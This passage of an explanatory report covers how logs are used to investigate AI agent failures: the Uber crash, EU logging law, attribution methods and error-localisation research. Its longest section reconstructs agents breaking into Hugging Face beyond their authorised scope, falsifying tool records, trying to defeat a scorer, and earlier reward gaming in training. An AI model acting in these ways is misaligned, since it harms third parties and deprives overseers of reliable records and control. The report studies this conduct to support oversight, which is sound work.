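|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and travelling along the next lane |
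| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Operator takes the steering wheel |

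The system detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It predicted paths by combining an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along a lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as static.

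Each time the system changed the woman's classification, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

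After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. The system was not designed to brake at the maximum allowed just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

An investigator would have needed the design rules as well as the classification history. From the changing labels alone, they might have suspected poor sensors or concluded that better classification was the only remedy. With the rule about earlier positions, they could see another possible fix, which is to keep tracking an object's movement even when the system is unsure what the object is. This is why Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep both system documentation and activity logs.

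Volvo's factory-fitted recorders would not have filled the gap, because they covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and mostly duplicated the data from Uber's system. The NTSB used the overlap to check that the two records of the car's motion matched. Volvo's collision-avoidance system was off whenever Uber's system was driving, so its recorder had no data on how it operated.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to brake without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and prevented the crash. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it tested a whole new version,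 the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The software's failure only partly explained the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed failings in Uber's safety management as contributing factors. Investigators needed different records to establish what the operator was doing. She told them she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme.

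A camera inside the Uber test car recorded the operator looking down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Uber could have reviewed this kind of footage throughout the test programme, but the NTSB found that it rarely did, so the company got little safety benefit from a useful recording.

### What European law requires

Companies often have a free choice about how much of this to record, but the EU AI Act sets a minimum for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems' automatic logging must be possible throughout their lifetime and cover events relevant to three purposes:

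- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- monitoring the system's operation while organisations use it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify which specific data other systems must record, according to the guide *Record keeping*.

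Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, mainly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

EU lawmakers delayed these rules in 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and law enforcement. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. The minimum retention period has little force before those dates because it applies to the logs that Article 12 requires.

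The German engineering association VDE says in *EU AI Act* (2025) that these duties aim for traceability, transparency and accountability. Article 12 requires a log to record events but not to explain them. A provider could record every deletion with its time and result and still be unable to distinguish the three causes in the orders case. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 might not apply to it.

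Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are less settled than the law. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. In mid-2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still planning its reports on securing AI agents. The IETF's minimum audit fields are still a draft, and they would not have settled the email case. A company that wants to diagnose failures therefore has to choose many of the fields itself.

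### What fuller records cost

Recording more does not have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, their program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of risk and checks it against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the call and the decision.

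Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an agent that makes 100 tool calls would lose less than a second at the median delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks and built the program, so an independent test might produce less favourable results. Aegis records the tool call and the decision about it but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it, so the measured delay doesn't cover recording the whole chain.

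Text takes up little storage space. At 0.4 megabytes per run, a company that does 1,000 runs a day would accumulate about 73 gigabytes in six months, less than the internal states of the single run described above. Screenshots and copies of the files an agent worked on take up far more space. A company can save some of that space by storing a file only when the agent changes it, as long as it can still recover the original version.

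Privacy is a harder constraint because the fields that explain a failure are often the most sensitive. An agent's context may include customers' messages, medical details or passwords, and a complete log puts them all in one place. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers put redacted logs in incident reports and keep the full versions for investigators who request them. This limits who can see the data, but the developer still has to store and protect it.

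Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting entries or storing hashes in place of the content, but they acknowledge that they haven't established which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. That depends on what the auditor needs to find out. A hash is enough to check which attachment the agent sent. But if a company stores only the hash of a web page the agent read, nobody can later search that page for a planted instruction unless a copy survives elsewhere.

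Deleting logs early protects privacy, but it can destroy the evidence before anyone notices a failure. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store no data by default for some approved customers. Under that arrangement, a thorough investigation may be impossible unless the customer keeps its own records.

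Companies can also be wrong about which logs they have. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, an executive at the security company LevelBlue, describes investigating incidents in which employees used AI tools without their employer's approval. On numerous occasions, her team asked for logs and the company replied three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company, but she says they are likely to disappear first. Her account is based on her firm's cases and doesn't include figures, but any company could check for the same problem by trying to retrieve the logs of a month-old run before it needs them.

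Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This seems a sensible compromise because it avoids storing every conversation for years. It would still miss a slow failure in work that seemed harmless, such as an agent introducing small errors into a spreadsheet that nobody checks until the end of the year.

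### Recovering information when the logs are missing

Sometimes only an agent's output survives. For instance, several agents may write parts of a report, and someone may then paste it into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues report experiments in which their method, implicit execution tracing, recovered some of this information from the text.

The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, and the method slightly shifts their probabilities according to a secret key for each agent. The shift is too small to identify an agent from a few words, but over a longer passage it forms a statistical pattern. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a change of agent wherever the best match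 changes.

The tests used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. The passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, measured as the shared text divided by all the text in either passage. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions, with a similarity score of 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1.

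The researchers also damaged the evidence by removing the agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between their turns or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. With every name removed, agent-level attribution succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternative methods. This is clearly better, but still too unreliable to assign blame to a particular agent. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to erase the pattern, which they list as an open problem.

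Even perfect attribution would recover only a narrow part of the record. It could show which agent wrote a paragraph, but not which agents had communicated. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't check compliance with a policy or repair an altered log. In the orders case, the method might identify the agent that wrote a message reporting the deletion, but it could not recover the environment tool's reply, because no agent wrote it.

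## Reconstructing what happened from very long logs

An investigator can also have more records than anyone can read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hugging Face, a team of outside researchers and OpenAI each reconstructed the incident from a different part of the record. Their accounts largely agree on what the agents did but differ on why, and they point to different fixes.

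### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes a task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into the program, and its instructions allow it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

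Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

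Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. According to its technical report, staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies identified the source of the attack only by comparing their evidence.

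### What Hugging Face could infer from actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's first reconstruction of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff used AI agents to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because a log of an attack is full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

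The action log was enough for Hugging Face to close the weaknesses in its systems, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. None of these repairs required knowing who the attacker was. But the company didn't know which model had carried out the attack, and suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open one. A reader of the log could reasonably have assumed that the attacker was a criminal using an AI tool.

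On 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Grouping makes a log like this easier to follow, but spending one minute on each cluster would still take more than 100 hours. Reviewers can start with 11 July, when 7,677 of the actions, or about 44%, took place, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

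Hugging Face also inferred a motive from the timeline: the agents expected it to host material from their test, and broke in to steal the solutions instead of solving the tasks themselves. It had found no motive in much the same log on 16 July, but had since learned that the agents were taking a test, which helped explain their actions.

The actions fit this inference. For example, OpenAI found that agents downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. An agent looking for solutions would take those files, but so would an agent that wanted to study recordings of earlier attempts and learn how the scorer graded them. The download would produce the same log entry in both cases, just as all three causes of the deleted orders table produced the same log line.

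### What the agents' reasoning added

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of those entries were fragments of files, and the full set came to more than 70,000 messages and files once reassembled.

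Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. By then, the agents could already produce the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the permitted flaw. They needed a way to pass this check, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of other runs.

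Many agents had also decided that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. They had some grounds for this, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the permitted flaw. The developers didn't intend this, but it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

The agents believed the scorer checked their transcripts, but as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. This mistaken belief seems to have driven much of the agents' effort, and an investigator with only Hugging Face's action log could not have discovered it. If the agents had known the check was off, many might have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have had inflated test scores and no obvious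 sign that anything was wrong.

The main evidence on motive comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model read them and labelled each agent with every aim it found.

| Aim found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
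| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also labeled each agent's primary aim, choosing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. These figures support the researchers' conclusion only weakly. The researchers did not check the labels in detail, and the second category mixes two aims, since an agent might want records of other runs in order to learn about the scorer.

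A reader also learns little about how the attack began from the busiest hour. Two days earlier, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's CyberGym runs on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. It thought the dataset might contain useful information, which is compatible with either motive. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something.

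The case that the agents were after the scorer is stronger when it is based on their situation. They already had their flags, and many thought their tasks had no solution, so stolen solutions would have been of limited use to them. Most of the agents seem to have been interested in solutions too, so this doesn't show that Hugging Face was wrong, but it does make the scorer look like the more important aim.

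The transcripts also help show whether the agents were confused or knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then argued for continuing because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The researchers searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of remark and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. If the agents reported their reasoning honestly, a simple misunderstanding of the instructions can't explain the attack.

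Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, although a few agents held back. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and did not join in, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

### What OpenAI found in its own history

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation but still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. It mainly adds an account of how the models came to behave this way and how staff missed the signs, two questions the outside researchers had agreed not to investigate.

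OpenAI first looked at which tasks the agents had been working on. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that the agents turned to the board when they were stuck. It doesn't prove that all 198 tasks are impossible, since some may only be very hard.

The 22% figure is also lower than the developers' estimate of 30% to 40%. This may be because models sometimes got the right flag by a route the instructions ruled out, which would count as a correct answer. The estimate may also be too high.

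OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when given more room to reason. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and the model rarely gave up on a task. Persistence helps when a task can be solved, but here it gave stuck agents more time to look for a way around the rules.

OpenAI then searched the records of earlier training. In this training, a model receives a reward when an automated check accepts its work, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website that had no setting for this. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and also received the reward.

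Over one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI measured a rise in how often agents probed systems they weren't supposed to access. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. This makes training a plausible cause of the July attack. To establish this more firmly, OpenAI would need to compare the research model with one trained in the same way but without those rewards.

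There had also been several warnings before the attack.

- On 26 May, agents gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. Around the same time, an internal team noticed this kind of access and saw an agent using a message board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and found that they were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
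- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI later established that its agents had done so.
- On 7 July, after making repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Some of their colleagues had seen the board in June but did not recognise its importance and pass the information on, which better logs alone would not have fixed.

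OpenAI now uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. The people who received the alert in June let the run continue, so OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

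### How each account leads to a different fix

| Account | Main records | Cause it points to | Fix that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Action logs | Agents wanted the test solutions | Keep solutions where agents under test can't reach them |
| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts and message board | Agents had impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about the scorer | Repair the tasks and let agents report that one can't be solved |
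| OpenAI | Training runs, alerts and staff decisions | Training rewarded going out of bounds, and staff misjudged the warnings | Change the rewards, monitor reasoning and escalate alerts sooner |

OpenAI has announced the fixes that follow from its own account. The other two are inferences, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess remedies.

If OpenAI had acted only on the motive Hugging Face inferred and moved every test solution out of reach, agents trying to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to break in. The fix might even have made matters worse, because Hugging Face's other private data would then have been the most promising place to look.

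Repairing ExploitGym would probably have done more, since no model had solved the vast majority of the tasks discussed on the board. But the earliest signs of trouble came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. A model with this habit would probably do the same on the next broken task, and OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended.

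Changing the rewards addresses the habit itself, but nobody will know how well it works until OpenAI has trained and tested new models. Meanwhile, OpenAI has strengthened the isolation around its agents. This helps whichever explanation is right but leaves the cause in place, as does removing an agent's permission to delete production tables.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym, and used it to test how much its usual safeguards matter. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. This suggests that a model's surroundings strongly affect its behaviour. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

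### Gaps in the record

The outside researchers began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI gave them roughly 200 more during their first visit. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a sample shows the attack well but can miss the work that led up to it. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they traced only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

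OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers already had some of them. This time, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. They could now see which agents had written and read a message and follow projects from one agent to the next. The fuller set also showed that some agents had falsified records of their tool calls, which the researchers hadn't known after their first two visits.

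Even in this set, most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity. Some end early, and others have gaps because the agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the transcript. The reset also erased the agent's memory of that period, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it had sent but did not remember sending. The board therefore served as a second record that exposed gaps in the transcripts. The researchers believe they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

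The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example by checking a clock. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 and later that it was 11:00, with 100 entries in between. The researchers would estimate that the 50th entry occurred at 10:30, but if the first command had taken 50 minutes, the true time would be about 10:55.

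OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were usually accurate when the researchers tested them. Errors still matter when two events are close together, because an investigator who gets their order wrong may mistake an effect for a cause. One estimate placed a falsified tool record before the message board existed. The researchers suspect that the time or the order of entries was wrong, or that the agent hadn't falsified anything at that point.

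At least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, contain falsified tool records, where the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But more skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so the researchers can't rule out that they missed some.

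OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that the transcripts they received from OpenAI had been altered by agents. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The researchers also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution when it had just taken part in an attack, but it meant nobody could put the model back in the same situation to test, for example, whether a solvable task would have kept it away from the message board. The researchers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

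OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. The researchers could investigate why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

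### Relying on AI to read the logs

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them once. On the last visit, OpenAI let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute with GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to cover the same text in under four minutes. The researchers used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

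The researchers described a behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listing the entries that seemed to show it. For each entry, the model wrote an explanation and scored its importance from 1 to 5. An AI agent then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the others, looked up their context and wrote a summary. The researchers read many of these summaries and checked some of the passages behind them. They ran 12 such searches on the full set, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

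An important event can disappear at any of these stages. GPT-5.6 Sol may fail to list it, give it a low score or leave it out of the summary. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records. A later search designed to find them still missed those of the agent that had started the message board. The AI agents also left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. The agents also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

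Results also depended on how the researchers defined a behaviour. About 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition. The figure rose to about 50% under looser definitions that also covered some other ways of interfering with the scorer. A reader who saw only one of these figures could misjudge how common the behaviour was, even though neither is necessarily wrong.

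The researchers were also concerned that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as harmless diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. It argued that other agents had approved the change and that, as far as the agent submitting it knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

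If the AI consistently interprets the agents' behavior too charitably, an investigator will underestimate how often they acted deliberately. This bias may also have affected the researchers' finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans, because that finding is based largely on searches by the same model.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did, would reduce this risk but would not remove the ordinary errors. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its AI analysis.

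Some findings depend on the AI much less than others. Anyone with the transcripts can check in minutes that an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope. A person could also check the tracing of 100 random messages to their authors, one message at a time. The 60% and 30% figures for the agents' main motives are harder to verify, because someone would have to read 100 very long transcripts and judge the main motive in each. The count of about 700 attackers also came from an AI search, but an error of a few dozen would not change the account much.

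Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than in their understanding of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

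## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

After putting the events in order, an investigator still has to find where the run went wrong, which is often well before the first visible problem. In a hypothetical case, a shop asks an agent to refund the delivery fee for every parcel that arrived more than five days late. The shop's delivery table records delays in hours, in a column labelled only "delay".

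| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the refund rule | The fee is €8 per parcel |
| 2 | Queries the deliveries table under a misspelled name | Error: no such table |
| 3 | Queries the right table and notes that "delay" is in days | No error, but the unit is wrong |
| 4 | Selects every parcel with a delay above 5 | 900 parcels, though only 30 were more than five days late |
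| 5 | Removes duplicate rows | 850 parcels |
| 6 | Calculates the total | €6,800 |
| 7 | Submits the refunds as one batch | The payment tool rejects any batch above €5,000 |
| 8 | Splits the refunds into two batches of €3,400 | Both go through |

The run went wrong at step 3. If the agent had read the delays as hours, it would have selected 30 parcels and submitted a batch of €240. Someone who searched this log for error messages would find steps 2 and 7 instead. The misspelling did no harm, so an engineer might blame step 7 and raise the payment limit. The next mistaken batch would then go through in one piece.

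### Defining the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) formally defines the decisive error. For a run τ, Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one, keeping everything before it and letting the later steps change accordingly. The error at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive error.

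Step 3 of the refund run qualifies. Step 8 may qualify too, because the agent could have asked why the total was so large, found the wrong unit and started again. Step 3 is earlier, so it is the decisive error.

In their definition of the decisive error, Zhang and colleagues adjust the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes step 2 the decisive error, because a run with the right table name and no later mistakes would succeed. The definition works better if the later steps change only in response to the correction. Fixing the misspelling would then lead the agent to misread the column one step sooner.

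In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In the refund run this is also step 3, since the agent recovered from the misspelling immediately. In real runs, the two approaches can identify different steps. In one run that Barke and colleagues describe, Zhang and colleagues had marked an error, but the agents got past it by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving an invented file path.

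Both definitions also depend on what counts as a failure. If the failure is that the shop paid the wrong customers, stopping at step 8 would have prevented it. If the failure is that the shop didn't complete the right refunds, the agent would also have had to find the unit error.

### What the 2025 datasets found

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models could find decisive errors. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

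The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried three search methods. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole log before naming an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

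The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task available to the model.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent at fault, but its best result for the step where the run went wrong was barely better than guessing. Guessing did fairly well because many of the runs had ten steps or fewer. On Magentic-One, a more mature system with runs of up to 130 steps, none of the three methods found the right step more than 8.8% of the time, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest runs. A combined method used the all-at-once method to name the agent, then went through only that agent's steps one by one. It found the right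 step 12.3% of the time.

The methods were more useful when a rough answer was enough. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once method picked a step within five of the correct one 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall, so an engineer could have used them to decide which agent to improve first.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set a different task, to find and classify every error in a run. Their dataset has 841 errors across 148 runs, an average of almost six per run. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of the errors in research tasks and 5% in software tasks. These results are from early 2025 models, but even a perfect list of errors would be only a first step. For the refund run, it would include the misspelling, and someone would still have to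 work out which error mattered.

MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of multi-agent failures, classifies failures by type, not by where they occur in a run. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises it as 14 types in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of results. MAST's annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

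That is a high score, but people can agree on the type of a failure without knowing what to change. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents, lists "fail to ask for clarification" and "no or incomplete verification" among the types. Both fit the refund run, because the agent neither asked about the unit nor checked it, but an engineer could not learn from either label that the column heading was missing its unit. Such labels are more useful for counting how often each problem recurs across hundreds of runs.

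### What the best 2026 results add

Barke and colleagues spent about 62 hours annotating 170 failed runs and built a system, AgentRx, to find the critical step. AgentRx writes rules based on the task, the available tools and any company policy, then checks each step against them. For example, if a shopping agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx counts the options in the reply from the agent's tool. A language model then reads the transcript and the list of broken rules and chooses the critical step.

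| Runs | Median length | GPT-5 alone | Best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the chosen step exactly matched the annotators' step. The 75% average improvement over earlier work that Barke and colleagues report is a relative gain over an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Compared with GPT-5 simply reading the transcript, AgentRx gained between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even that comparison favors AgentRx, because the version that did best varied from one set of runs to another. The high score on Flash is also less impressive because its runs typically have only three steps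 to choose from.

All of these scores treat the annotators' choice as correct. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested that assumption by restarting a coding agent from successive points in its failed runs and counting how often it then succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 80% of restarts from just before a step but only 30% from just after it, that step lowered its success rate by 50 percentage points. The researchers call the step with the largest drop the decisive step.

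Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the transcripts of 47 failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step or short range of steps with the largest drop. In another 26, they found no mistake. Of the 162 steps they marked, 107 showed no measured drop, and 43 came after the task was already practically lost. The two GPT-6 models also found mistakes in 8 out of 10 successful runs.

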